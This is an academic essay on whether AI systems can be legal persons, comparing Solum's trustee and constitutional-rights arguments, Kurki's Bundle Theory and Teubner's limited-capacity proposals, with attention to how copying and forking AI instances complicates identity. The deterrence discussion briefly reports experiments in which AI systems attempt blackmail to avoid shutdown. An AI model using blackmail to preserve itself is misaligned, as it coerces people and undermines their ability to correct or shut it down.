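# Solum, Kurki and Teubner on legal personhood for AI, and the problem of copies

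## What is a legal person, and what did Solum ask about AI in 1992?

A legal person is usually defined as anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, which includes human beings, companies and states. Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether an AI system could be one, and three accounts have been especially influential. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could do a job that the law reserves for persons, and whether it could ever deserve constitutional rights. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed in 2018 that AI systems receive limited legal capacities suited to their role. The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki argued in 2019 that legal personhood comes in separate parts, so an AI might have some of them without the rest. Copying is a problem for all three accounts,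 because anyone who holds a program can copy it exactly, which has no close parallel among human beings. A court may then have to consider a thousand candidates for personhood instead of one.

### Persons, contracts and copies

In the early twentieth century, the American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the classic definition of a legal person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". A human being fits this definition, and so does a company. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) writes that a company can usually sue and be sued, make contracts, incur debts, own property and be convicted of crimes. A ship is a more unusual case, because under admiralty law a claimant can sue the vessel itself and the court can find it "guilty".

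Solum takes from Gray the examples of the ship and the Roman temples that held legal rights, though Gray was uneasy about such examples. Gray saw little point in placing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it, and he thought the word "person" was a fiction wherever "intelligence" and "will" were missing. In a footnote, Solum gives the practical reply that somebody will call the tree trimmer if a tree is made liable for damage from its falling branches. Kurki objects instead that Gray's kind of definition is too simple, and he builds his own theory on that objection.

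Being a legal person is also different from mattering morally. *Personhood* (2004), an introduction for law students in the Legal Theory Lexicon, gives the corporation as the standard example of a legal person that is not considered a moral person.

A claim-right is a right that matches a duty someone else owes to the holder. If a bakery agrees to buy a hundred sacks of flour from a mill, the mill has a duty to deliver the flour and the bakery has a claim-right to delivery. Likewise, the bakery has a duty to pay and the mill has a claim-right to payment. People also say the bakery has a right to buy from a rival mill next month, but that is only a permission, because no one owes the bakery anything as a result. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished these uses of "right" in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913).

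Neither the duty nor the claim-right existed before the two firms agreed. The ability to create them is a competence, which is the legal ability to change legal relations by one's own act. Someone can have a claim-right without the competence to create it. Kurki (2023) points out in *Legal Personhood* that an infant can be a party to a contract, but a representative has to make it for her, whereas an adult can make it herself.

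Suppose the bakery hands its ordering to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent runs on model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. Starting the agent creates an instance, one running copy of the model, which builds up its own notes on suppliers and prices. If the bakery opens a second shop and duplicates the instance, including its notes, that is a fork. The two agents then develop separately as each learns about its own shop. If the second shop fails and the owner pools both sets of notes in a single agent, that is a merge. Agents can also create copies themselves, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes copies that persist and act in workflows of their own.

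None of this is a problem for the mill at present. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths* that the law treats an electronic agent as an extension of its user, so the agent's actions bind the user much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The bakery is therefore the buyer, however many agents it runs. If the agent were itself the buyer, someone would have to determine which agent that was.

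Legal personhood raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which rights, duties and competences make up legal personhood. The second is whether only human beings and their associations can have it, or also rivers, animals and programs. The third is which particular thing has it. After the fork, does the older agent owe the mill its money, does the newer one, do both, or should the mill claim against the weights they share? This third question is about individuation, which covers what counts as one entity, how many there are, and when a later one is the same as an earlier one.

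Courts seldom have to ask this question about a human being, who has one body, or a company, which has an entry in a register. Kurki separates what it means to be a legal person from which entities are, can be and should be legal persons. He mentions personal identity as a topic in metaphysics, for instance whether John Smith at seventy is the same person as John Smith at ten. A theory may explain well what legal personhood consists in and what can have it, and still not help a judge with the two bakery agents.

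### An AI as trustee

Solum wrote in 1992 that no program of the time had capacities that would justify serious inquiry by a court. That remark is now out of date, and so is the picture of an AI as one program on one machine. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that what people call a "single" AI agent is already often a group of instances based on several models.

Solum was addressing a philosophical debate over whether a machine could think, not drafting legislation. Alan Turing had proposed replacing that question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. John Searle had answered with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that outsiders take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding anything.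 Solum thought the debate had lost its practical stakes, so he proposed recasting it as a legal question, which a court would have to decide and whose answer would have consequences.

Solum's first case is a trust. A trustee holds legal title to property and must manage it for a beneficiary, on terms set by the settlor, the person who created the trust. Solum imagines an expert system taking over this work in three stages. At first the program buys securities, sends out payments and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program follows the terms. Then the program becomes the better investor. Settlors notice that trusts do worse when the human overrides it, and they start to require the trustee to take its advice. One human can now look after thousands or tens of thousands of trusts, signing what the program prepares and spending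 hardly any time on each. In the last stage a settlor names the program as trustee instead of a human, to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

Solum asks whether the law could accept an AI program as a trustee. American trust law already allowed governments and corporations to serve, so a trustee did not have to be human, although a corporation has human directors. Solum starts with the easiest trust he can think of, one that invests only in publicly traded securities, pays the income to named people, and includes instructions for events such as a death. He assumes that the program can do all this competently, which leaves two objections.

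The responsibility objection is that a trustee who manages the money carelessly must make good the loss, and a program has nothing to pay with. Solum answers that the program could buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human would pay. If insurance covers the loss, the beneficiary gets the compensation that liability exists to provide. But an insurance policy is a contract, and Solum notes in passing, when he discusses how the program would hire a lawyer, that whether an AI can make a contract at all depends on whether the law treats it as a person. His reply therefore works only if the law grants the AI the power to make contracts along with the trusteeship. Insurance also doesn't address the effect on incentives. Chesterman argues that a liable machine gives its makers a way to disclaim responsibility for what they built.

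Insurance also may not cover intentional wrongdoing, and it cannot replace a prison sentence. Solum considers three reasons for punishment: deterrence, desert and educating the public. He says there is nothing to deter because the system he has described is incapable of stealing. He finds it hard to see how an expert system could deserve punishment, and he thinks switching off a program would do little to teach the public that trustees must take their office seriously. He observes that corporations raise the same puzzles and that courts convict them anyway. He concludes that an AI could satisfy at least some of the policies behind a trustee's liabilities.

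The deterrence step in Solum's argument has held up least well. It works only because he stipulated an honest machine, and he conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information it had got from other AIs. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which current systems, under the right conditions, attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown. Deterrence matters again for a machine like that, but Chesterman notes that a fine would shape an AI's behaviour only if it were programmed to maximise economic gain.

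The judgment objection is that following rules, however elaborate, is not the same as exercising discretion. Solum gives it three forms. The first is that circumstances can change. If a settlor orders investment in Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution follows, a sensible trustee stops buying, but the program might continue because the prices are low. The second is that the trustee may have to decide what is fair, as when a beneficiary who receives the income for life suddenly needs more, which would leave less for whoever inherits the capital. The third is that somebody may sue, and the trustee then has to judge whether to settle and whether its own lawyers are wasting the trust's money.

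Careful drafting helps with all of these. The trust's terms can allow investment on any major exchange, rule out all special requests, or bring in a human when a lawsuit arrives. But no drafter can foresee everything, and a clause requiring the program to hand over when circumstances change is useless if the program cannot tell that they have changed. Solum also warns against overestimating human trustees, since they make many bad decisions in litigation.

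Solum found no category of limited-purpose trustee in the law, so anyone who may run a simple trust may also run the most complicated one. To serve as an ordinary trustee, an AI would therefore have to cope with novelty, show a sense of fairness and make the decisions a client makes in a lawsuit. Solum thought that a machine that passed the Turing test would more than meet this standard, and that one that failed might meet it too, because a trustee does not need to be able to chat about topics such as baseball.

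The law could instead create a limited office for AIs, with a human in reserve for the hard decisions. A critic might reply that the human in reserve is the real trustee. If the critic means that discretion is the essence of trusteeship, Solum disagrees, because he does not believe legal concepts have essences apart from the purposes people use them for. If the critic is making a practical point, Solum asks what anyone gains by calling the human the trustee. The AI may run many thousands of trusts and need the human in a few of them, or in none. It holds title, picks the investments and writes the cheques, while the supposed real trustee is an unidentified person who has never had contact with the trust. He compares this to a friend who agrees to act as trustee on the understanding that a new trustee will step in if there is litigation. If there is no litigation and the friend serves to the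 end, nobody would say that the unnamed replacement had been the trustee all along. Even where a human does step in, he thinks people would say something like "The AI was the trustee until June 7, then a human took over."

### An AI that claims constitutional rights

In the other scenario, set much further in the future, AIs drive cars, manage factories and write best-selling romances, and people deal with them daily as independent, intelligent beings. One of them argues in court that nobody may own it under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Solum asks whether an AI should have such rights for its own sake. He sets aside easier arguments based on benefits to humans. For instance, free speech for AIs might be justified because it would give human listeners useful information. He then considers three objections to giving AIs rights for their own sake.

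The first objection is that AIs are not human. Corporations are not human either and have some constitutional rights, but Solum gives this little weight because a corporation may only be a placeholder for its shareholders' rights. Some claim that "person" simply means "human". Solum replies that the concept developed when there were no other candidates for personhood, and that it might change if some appeared. Someone may still insist that humans should look after humans, whatever AIs turn out to be like. Solum thinks this resembles slave owners' reasoning about race, but he admits that his intuition does not refute it. He answers the fear that AIs with rights might take over by saying that if they are that dangerous, we should not build them.

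Solum gives most space to what he calls the "missing something" argument, which holds that some quality is essential to personhood, that no computer can have it, and that a computer that behaves as if it has this quality is only simulating it. He considers six candidates for the missing quality: a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something), feelings, interests and free will. He rules out souls and interests as grounds for a legal decision because they depend on religious or philosophical views of the good life that citizens of a pluralist society do not share.

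Solum treats the other four alike, as his imagined trial over consciousness shows. The AI testifies that it is conscious. The owner's lawyer says it is a zombie, a machine that acts conscious but isn't. The AI's lawyer replies that nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness either, and that everyone infers it from what people do and say. Solum expects the jurors' ordinary dealings with AIs to settle the matter. If treating AIs as conscious has become practical, he expects the jurors not to be much impressed by the objection that the behaviour is not "real".

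Solum's test also covers the processes behind an AI's behaviour. He accepts that a clever program might produce the outward signs of consciousness without those processes, just as a simulated earthquake shakes nothing. If cognitive science one day explains how consciousness arises, and an AI turns out to have only the signs, that knowledge would probably be decisive against it, however convincing it had been in conversation. But he denies that anyone yet knows enough to rule out machine consciousness in advance. This position is more cautious than his courtroom scene suggests. It makes the AI's claim depend on evidence about both its behaviour and its underlying processes, and in 1992 there was almost none of either.

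The last objection is that people make AIs and are therefore entitled to own them, as John Locke thought people own the products of their labour. Solum replies that, by that reasoning, parents would own their children. Locke avoided the conclusion by saying that God makes children, but most people reject it without relying on his theology. The fact that children are natural and AIs artificial does not justify ownership either. If scientists built an exact duplicate of a human being from raw chemicals, the duplicate would not be a slave. The argument from ownership therefore adds nothing, because whether an AI is property depends on whether it is entitled to be treated as a person.

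An AI's inner life matters for the constitutional rights at issue but not for serving as a trustee. A trust's beneficiary needs someone to invest prudently and pay on time, and Searle's man in the Chinese Room, who understands nothing but makes no mistakes, could do that. The constitutional rights protect the holder for the holder's own sake. Solum argues that such rights presuppose a being with ends of its own, and that a being with no self-awareness has none. If its life cannot go well or badly from its own point of view, there seems to be no reason to protect it, even if it is competent and useful to others.

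Solum leaves the question of AI personhood open. He concludes that existing theories of personhood cannot settle the borderline cases in advance, because people formed their intuitions in a world where every person they met was human. He thinks an answer has to wait until life with AIs makes the question urgent, and that this experience may change how people understand it. Until then, he wants judges to avoid grand theory and reason from familiar cases, on grounds that citizens with different convictions can accept.

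### What the essay leaves out

Solum never discusses copying, though a few passages come close to the problem. He writes about "an AI" or "the AI", as one would write about a human applicant.

Solum comes closest to the problem of copies with his example of a single AI that administers many thousands of trusts. If the same software ran as a separate instance for each trust, his description would fit either one trustee with thousands of trusts or thousands of trustees with one trust each. The difference would matter if something went wrong. For example, if a court removed the trustee of one trust for carelessness, the beneficiaries of the others would want to know whether they had lost their trustee too.

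In a footnote to his argument about ownership, Solum remarks that an AI's software and the hardware it runs on may have different owners. He assumes that this makes no difference to his argument, and for the question of slavery it probably doesn't. But it means that "the AI" could refer to a program or to a machine, and that the two can be separated. In another footnote, he mentions AIs that reproduce themselves, but only because people would then need less of an incentive to build AIs.

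The artificial human duplicate comes closer still to the problem of copies, since it is a copy of a person. Solum uses it to show that an artificial origin does not make anyone a slave. He does not ask whether the duplicate would be the same person as the original, with a claim to the original's house and a share of the original's debts. Near the end, he lists several unsettled questions about legal status, including how courts should treat criminal defendants with multiple personalities. He leaves that question open, and it differs from copying because it involves several candidates for legal personhood in one body rather than one candidate in several places.

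The June 7 handover is easy to describe because one trustee stops and a different one starts. If the operator instead forked Solum's AI trustee that day, both instances could have the full records of the trust and go on buying shares for it. The trustee's name in the trust deed would then fit two programs, and Solum's test of competence could not be used to decide between them, because both can do the job equally well.

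## How does Kurki's Bundle Theory work, and what does it say about AI?

Kurki asks what it means to be a legal person, whereas Solum asked whether an AI could do a particular job or deserve particular rights. On Kurki's Bundle Theory, legal personhood is a cluster of separate but connected elements, which he calls incidents. The law could therefore let an AI make contracts, for example, without giving it all the incidents that a human adult has.

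### Rights without personhood

Kurki calls the usual definition of a legal person the Orthodox View, and he distinguishes several versions. On the loosest version, anything that has a legal right or duty is a legal person. A stricter version requires both. A New York court relied on the stricter version in 2014, when it refused to extend rights to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. But infants cannot bear legal duties either, and the law counts them as persons. A third version, dominant in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, defines a legal person as anything with the capacity to hold rights.

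Kurki's main objection is that some holders of rights are not legal persons. Animal welfare laws protect animals from some kinds of cruelty, but lawyers generally agree that animals are not legal persons. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War could appeal criminal convictions, even though the law treated them as property. If having a right were enough for legal personhood, animals would be legal persons and those slaves would have been too.

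Whether an animal welfare law gives the animal a right or only restricts people depends on what a right is. On the interest theory, which Kurki prefers, an animal has a right if someone else's duty serves its interests, so welfare laws do give animals rights. On the will theory, a right is control over someone else's duty, such as a lender's power to demand repayment or waive it. Animals then have no rights, but neither do infants, as Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. The slave's right of appeal counts as a right even on the will theory. The Orthodox View therefore conflicts with common beliefs about who is a legal person, whichever theory of rights is correct. Kurki's argument has less force against a defender of the Orthodox View who is willing to give up those beliefs and say that animals have been legal persons all along.

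Kurki has a separate argument against defining legal personhood as a capacity for rights. Suppose a woman called Solveig can own property and make contracts, but anyone may hit or kill her without legal consequences. She has a capacity for rights, yet it would be strange to call her a legal person. He concludes that legal personhood consists partly in actually having certain protections.

The same issue could arise for robots. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a society that believes its humanoid household robots feel pain. Its legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act, which prohibits some particularly gratuitous acts of cruelty towards them. If the robots matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights. But people can still buy, sell and switch off the robots, so Kurki doubts that they are legal persons. He thinks they probably would be if nobody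 could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

### The incidents

Kurki divides the incidents into passive ones, which an infant can have, and active ones, which require an ability to act in law.

| Kind | Incident | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Fundamental protections | The law protects the entity's life, liberty and bodily integrity |
| Passive | Capacity to benefit from special rights | A representative can, for example, make a contract in the entity's name |
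| Passive | Capacity to own property | The entity can have assets of its own |
| Passive | Insusceptibility to being owned | Nobody can own the entity |
| Passive | Standing | The entity can go to court, if necessary through a representative |
| Passive | Victim status | Criminal law can recognise the entity as the victim of a crime |
| Passive | Capacity to undergo legal harms | A wrongdoer may have to compensate the entity |
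| Active | Legal competences | The entity can manage its other incidents without a representative |
| Active | Onerous legal personhood | The entity answers for its own crimes and other wrongs |

A legal person does not need every incident on the list, and no exact number of incidents turns a nonperson into a person. Some human beings have been neither persons nor things. For example, medieval England and Sweden stripped outlaws of their rights, but nobody could own an outlaw. Claudio Novelli and co-authors call such theories "clustered", in contrast to "singularist" theories, which treat legal personhood as a single status.

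Solum also wrote of a "bundle of rights and duties" that varies from one kind of legal person to another. But he worked from Gray's definition, so his bundle only describes what a legal person has. For Kurki, the contents of the bundle determine whether something is a legal person at all. Liebman notes that for Gray, having rights without duties was enough to be a legal person, so the household robots would qualify as soon as the Robot Welfare Act passed. On Kurki's theory, they would have too few incidents to be legal persons.

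### What kind of AI could be a legal person?

Kurki rejects the view, held by some writers, that a legislature can make anything a legal person. His example is a sip of coffee that he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. He finds it hard to understand what a law that made the sip a legal person would even mean. Passive personhood, in his view, requires the ability to hold claim-rights, and normally only a being of ultimate value, one that matters for its own sake, can hold them. Active personhood requires the ability to bear duties or exercise competences. In his AI chapter, Kurki therefore denies that religious idols and bodies of water are legal persons, whatever a legislature or court declares. The declaration may be valid law, but he would describe its effect differently. In the case of an idol, he attributes the rights and duties to whoever administers it.

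This position also affects how he reads laws about machines. Virginia's traffic code gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki suggests that this may just be shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, since the same code gives rights to electric bicycles. Even if the robots have rights, they lack almost every incident in the table. If a driver ran one over, any compensation would presumably go to the robot's owner.

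Kurki's chapter on AI discusses personhood in three contexts, which can overlap. The first is ultimate value, which an AI has if it matters for its own sake. Such an AI can hold claim-rights, and the law could protect it as it protects an infant, without expecting it to act. Kurki takes no position on whether any AI will have ultimate value.

The responsibility context concerns whether an AI could be held responsible for harm. Solum's AI trustee was incapable of stealing, so there was no theft to deter. Kurki considers the more general proposal that programmers build AIs that always obey the law. He finds it inadequate because a programmer might refuse, an AI might misunderstand the law, and some breaches are useful. For example, a small hotel might break its contract with a family of four by moving them to a similar hotel across the road, at a discount, so that a family of twelve can stay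 together. Everyone is better off as a result.

Kurki therefore thinks that punishing an AI could make sense as a deterrent. He imagines an AI that weighs the expected profit from insider trading against the risk of a fine. A fine requires the AI to own property, but the law could also threaten to disable it. That threat could work even if the AI did not care about its own survival, as long as it recognised that it could not achieve its goals once disabled. The threat of disabling partly answers Chesterman's point that fines would deter only an AI that pursues economic gain, although it still assumes an AI that plans ahead and takes the threat into account.

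The third context is commerce, where the relevant abilities are owning property, making contracts and holding the rights that result. Kurki requires only that the AI's business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour to the contracts it has signed. It doesn't have to understand them as a conscious being might.

### Whose money, and whose decision?

Lawyers often sort commercial AIs into tools, representatives and legal persons. Kurki thinks this confuses two questions: whose assets and debts are at stake, and who controls the decisions. To separate them, he uses the idea of a legal platform, which is a set of legal positions that has a name, is integrated, and is separate from other platforms. Suppose that Mary, a vet, sets up a company called Mary Inc. for her practice. She now has two platforms, one under her own name and one under the company's. The positions within each platform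 are integrated, so if Mary signs a bad contract for herself, she can lose her house. The two platforms are separate because the company's creditors normally cannot take her house. But her personal creditors can usually reach the company's assets, because she owns the company.

Mary Inc. gives Mary a second platform but does not create a second person, because nothing new has come into existence that could have interests or make decisions. Mary just has another name under which to sign contracts. But Kurki accepts that a company with many members can be a legal person distinct from its owners, because its members pursue a shared project that does not reduce to any one member's plans, and normally no single member can end the arrangement alone.

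Separateness is how distinct an AI's platform is from its owner's. Independency is how far the AI can exercise competences without supervision. A teenager who owns property can have a separate platform without being fully independent, because her father's creditors cannot take her money, but he has some control over how she spends it. Kurki distinguishes three levels of each, and his examples fit into a grid.

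| | Unity: the AI has no platform apart from its owner's | Partial separation: the AI's platform is partly separate and the owner can revoke it | Total separation: the AI's platform is completely separate and nobody can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation: the law treats the AI's acts as the owner's | A bank's trading AI | | |
| Dependency: someone else can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts | An AI representative with no liability of its own | An AI representative that is liable for exceeding its authority; an AI-run subsidiary whose board can cancel trades | |
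| Independency: the AI acts without supervision | | An AI-run subsidiary whose owner stays out of individual trades | Bayern's company without members |

The trading AI buys and sells in the bank's name, faster than any human could check, and every trade binds the bank. If the AI were instead a representative, the bank would be its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The bank might then not be bound by a contract that the AI had no authority to make. The other party might want compensation from the AI itself, but could get it only if the AI could own property.

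In the third example, a bank sets up a subsidiary, lets an AI run it, and is not liable for its debts. Kurki compares this with the Roman peculium, a fund that a master let a slave manage and trade with. The master was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund, but he held title to whatever the slave acquired and could take back the fund at any time. The bank can likewise end its arrangement with the AI whenever it wants. Kurki therefore sees the AI-run subsidiary as an extension of the bank's legal personhood. This result is hard to reach under the Orthodox View, because the AI can decide whether to sue over a debt and the subsidiary has duties that the bank does not share.

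The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern describes a way to remove the owner. A contract can make legal consequences depend on almost any process, such as the day's temperature, so it can also make them depend on an AI's output. Bayern argues that a founder could set up a limited liability company with no board, under an agreement that the company will take whatever legal actions the AI determines, and then withdraw. The uniform act on such companies lets one exist without members for up to ninety days, and Bayern reads the limit as a default that the founder can waive. Kurki does not vouch for this reading of American law, but he accepts that if the arrangement worked, the AI would be a legal person. He does not place this company in his table, but it belongs in the last cell because its separation is complete and irrevocable and nobody supervises the AI.

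In 2023, Kurki added a third dimension for responsibility, because the party that controls an AI's contracts may not be the one responsible for the harm it causes. An AI might be responsible for all, some or none of that harm.

### The AI as administrator

Bayern's company is a problem for Kurki's theory. Under that theory, the AI cannot hold claim-rights if it has no ultimate value. But a customer who owes the company money must owe it to someone, and the company has no members.

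Kurki solves this by separating the interests someone has as an administrator from their personal ones. Suppose a foundation exists to preserve an old manuscript, and its board members do not care about the manuscript. As administrators, they still have an interest in nobody interfering with their work. When they leave, this interest passes to their successors along with their duties and competences. An AI that ran the foundation could have the same kind of interest, even if nothing mattered to it personally, because the interest comes from the human beings who thought the manuscript worth preserving.

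The AI would hold claim-rights only while it held the office. In Kurki's example, the foundation's rules require it to replace its AI every five years as technology improves. The old AI then loses its claim-rights because it no longer represents the foundation.

The argument becomes less convincing when an AI stops serving any human purpose. Kurki considers an AI that gains control of a company and, perhaps because of a programming error, uses it in a way that harms everyone, including the AI's creator. The AI then has no human project from which to derive an administrator's interests. Kurki says that it would still hold claim-rights as long as the law recognised its contracts, because otherwise some contractual duties would be owed to nobody. He adds that a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral error. He now bases the AI's claim-rights on the need to make sense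 of contract law, whereas before he based them on ultimate value or a human project.

Neither Kurki's AI chapter nor his 2023 book discusses copies. The replacement example comes closest, but there the old AI leaves office when the new one takes over. The foundation's rules determine which AI is the administrator, and they could do so even if the two programs were identical. Kurki does not consider two copies that both claim the office.

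In a footnote about Bayern's company, Kurki mentions a possible argument that the AI would acquire something like natural personhood, the kind human beings have. This would make copying harder to deal with. Mary can sell Mary Inc., but the platform in her own name stays with her from birth to death. If an AI had a platform of that kind, a court would need to know which AI the platform belonged to, and a foundation's rules wouldn't settle this.

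### Objections, and two statutes that ban AI personhood

Kurki admits that the Orthodox View is easier to explain than his theory and draws clearer boundaries. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping most of that simplicity by defining a legal person as a holder of fundamental rights, instead of any rights. Animals would then not be legal persons, if the protections they have now are too weak to count as fundamental. Kurki could reply that European companies are legal persons, although fundamental rights law in Europe typically does not cover them. Fasel could answer by using "fundamental" in a broader sense, but he would then have to say which of a company's rights qualify, which would bring him closer to a list of incidents.

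Another complaint is that many legal systems use "legal person" and "subject of rights" as synonyms, which makes it odd to say that something has rights but is not a person. Kurki responds by separating the two terms. Anything with a right or a duty is a legal subject, and a legal person is a subject with a large enough share of the incidents. This concedes something to the Orthodox View by keeping it as a theory of legal subjects.

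Laws in two American states test whether the distinction matters in practice. In 2022 Idaho banned granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2024 Utah barred its courts, legislature and agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person, which Liebman reads as the Orthodox View. Yet one Utah senator said during the debate that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person, which fits Kurki's theory better than it fits the bill's definition.

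Liebman considers three readings of what these bans mean for the separate incidents. The first is that they rule out every incident, but both states already protect some animals from unjustified killing, Utah lets a pet benefit from a trust, and the bans do not expressly repeal those laws. The second is that they rule out only the complete set of incidents, which would achieve little, since young children lack some incidents and are still persons. The third is that they rule out having enough incidents to count as a person, in which case a judge has to decide how many are enough. Neither statute settles, for instance, Liebman's question of whether a judge could give a sentient robot a right to a power source but not a right to own property.

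Kurki's commercial examples show how much the choice of reading matters. The bank's trading AI is lawful on all three readings because it has no rights or duties. An AI representative that could own property and pay compensation would be unlawful on the first reading and probably lawful on the other two. Bayern's company is harder to classify. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the legal status of companies. Linda Halsey, in an article on the Idaho law that Liebman cites, argues that the ban on AI personhood conflicts with the personhood of companies run by an AI. An Idaho court could treat the company as the legal person and the AI as its equipment, while the AI continued to make all the decisions.

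## Which AI entities would Teubner recognise, and for what purposes?

Teubner would give an AI system only the legal abilities that its role requires. Unlike Kurki, who started from the concept of a legal person and worked out what could satisfy it, Teubner starts from what people already do with software. Firms let programs negotiate and conclude contracts, and he wants lawyers to acknowledge this delegation instead of pretending that a human made every decision.

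### From rats to software agents

In 1522 a church court in Autun, France, tried the local rats for destroying the barley crop. As Teubner recounts in *Rights of Non-humans?* (2007), the court could not settle how much time to give the rats to appear, and they won by default. Western European courts held more than two hundred recorded animal trials between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Since then, lawyers have come to accept only human beings and their organisations as actors.

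Teubner thinks people treat nonhumans as persons because it helps them act under uncertainty. A buyer who faces an unfamiliar pricing program cannot see how it works, but she can make a low bid, watch the response and adjust her next offer. She has replaced the problem of what causes the program's behaviour with one she can handle, which is how it will react to her.

Teubner explains companies in a similar way, drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described an organisation as a chain of messages, not a group of people. The chain becomes an actor when its messages describe the organisation as a unit and people attribute decisions to that unit. Luhmann allowed only human beings and social systems such as companies to be actors. Teubner sees no compelling reason for that limit, and he borrows the term "actant" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who set much lower requirements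 for acting. But Teubner rejects Latour's idea of a single community that new actors join, so a program might count as an actor in contract law but not in politics.

By 2007, the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already let electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The Act attributes the result to the people who use the agents, but Teubner thought lawyers still had to decide what the program itself was doing.

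Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, describes software agents as flows of information to which society already attributes actions under certain conditions. A shorter version with the same title (Teubner, 2019) sets out a legal test of autonomy. The agent has to choose between alternatives by balancing several criteria. Its programmer can correct its behaviour afterwards but can neither predict nor explain it. The agent does not need consciousness, feelings or the ability to learn by itself. Solum wanted evidence about an AI's inner processes before granting it constitutional rights, but Teubner does not need such evidence because he is not proposing to protect software for its own sake.

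Teubner's test for autonomy depends partly on what people know. If programmers found a way to explain an agent's past choices, the agent would no longer count as autonomous, even though it had not changed.

Teubner distinguishes three risks and proposes a different legal status for each.

| Risk | How it arises | What the law would recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk | A user delegates decisions to software and cannot control them | The software agent, as a representative with limited capacity |
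| Association risk | Humans and software work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | The association of human and machine |
| Network risk | Many programs interact and nobody can single out an actor | A risk pool, of which the programs are parts |

### The agent as representative

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, illustrate the autonomy risk with a lawsuit. Samathur Li, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued an investment broker for $23 million over losses made by K1, a supercomputer that was supposed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and predict the prices of US stock futures. On 14 February 2018, Li lost more than $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price reaches a set level. Beckers and Teubner write that if the broker had fulfilled all its own duties, current law would give Li no compensation,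 because nobody is liable for mere machine failure.

Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, someone who uses another person to perform a contract is liable for that person's breaches. Teubner argues that equal treatment requires the same result when software does the job. K1 would commit the breach and the broker would pay for it, so K1 would need the legal capacity to breach a duty but no money of its own.

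Beckers and Teubner call the stop-loss order unlawful without identifying the duty it breached. An investor can lose money without anyone doing wrong, so a court would need a standard of competent trading for machines. The revised German edition of their book, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), includes a section on the "reasonable algorithm", a counterpart to the reasonable person, the standard courts use to judge whether a human was careless.

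Making contracts requires a further capacity. When the bakery's agent orders flour, most German lawyers would say the bakery's owner made the declaration, even if she knew nothing about the order. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction. In his view, the agent itself makes the declaration in the bakery's name, and the bakery becomes the buyer.

The usual objection is that software cannot make a declaration because it lacks awareness of making one. Teubner answers that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has already replaced this psychological requirement with objective norms. A court considers whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration, and whether the person was careless in not recognising this. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such social norms into software.

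For harm outside contracts, many lawyers favour strict liability, which makes the users of dangerous things pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Teubner thinks they misunderstand the danger, because strict liability covers the lawful use of something hazardous, whereas an autonomous agent causes harm by deciding wrongly. Strict liability rules also regularly exclude purely financial losses, so they might not help an investor such as Li. Beckers and Teubner object that if legislators extended the rules to financial losses, the broker would have to pay for every loss K1 caused, including losses from lawful trades.

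As a representative, the AI cannot own assets, contract in its own name or pay compensation. Beckers and Teubner make the user "exclusively liable as principal" and treat self-interested AIs with their own money as a possible future development. In Kurki's grid of commercial AIs, the agent comes closest to the representative with no liability of its own. In both cases, the other party may go uncompensated if the AI exceeds its authority, whereas German law can make a human representative pay.

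### Journalists and their software

To illustrate the association risk, Beckers and Teubner adapt the Panama Papers investigation, in which an international consortium of journalists used software to mark, sort and select documents from an enormous collection. In their version, the journalists publish false accusations of misconduct, even though the software worked as intended and they checked its results carefully. Nobody can therefore point to a single wrongful act by either the journalists or the software.

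In *Digital Personhood?*, an English summary of the 2018 article, Teubner proposes that the association of humans and machine should itself hold rights and obligations and be the party to any contract. If the bakery's owner and her agent wrote an order together, each revising the other's terms, the mill would have a contract with the two of them as a unit. In a liability case, a court would judge their conduct as a whole without having to separate their contributions.

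Teubner supports this proposal by claiming that such associations develop preferences and interests of their own, which cannot be reduced to those of their members. This is a strong claim to make about a newsroom and its document-sorting software. The legal proposal does not need it, because a court can assess joint work as a whole whether or not the association has interests.

A bigger difficulty is that an association without assets cannot compensate anyone. In *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021), Beckers and Teubner proposed enterprise liability for these cases, and their 2023 article explains how it would work. A court first attributes the wrongful act to the association, then makes the people and firms behind it pay. The victim sues the central firm, which is usually the software's producer but could be a news organisation that controls the work. That firm can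 recover part of the money from the others, according to how much each benefits from and controls the association.

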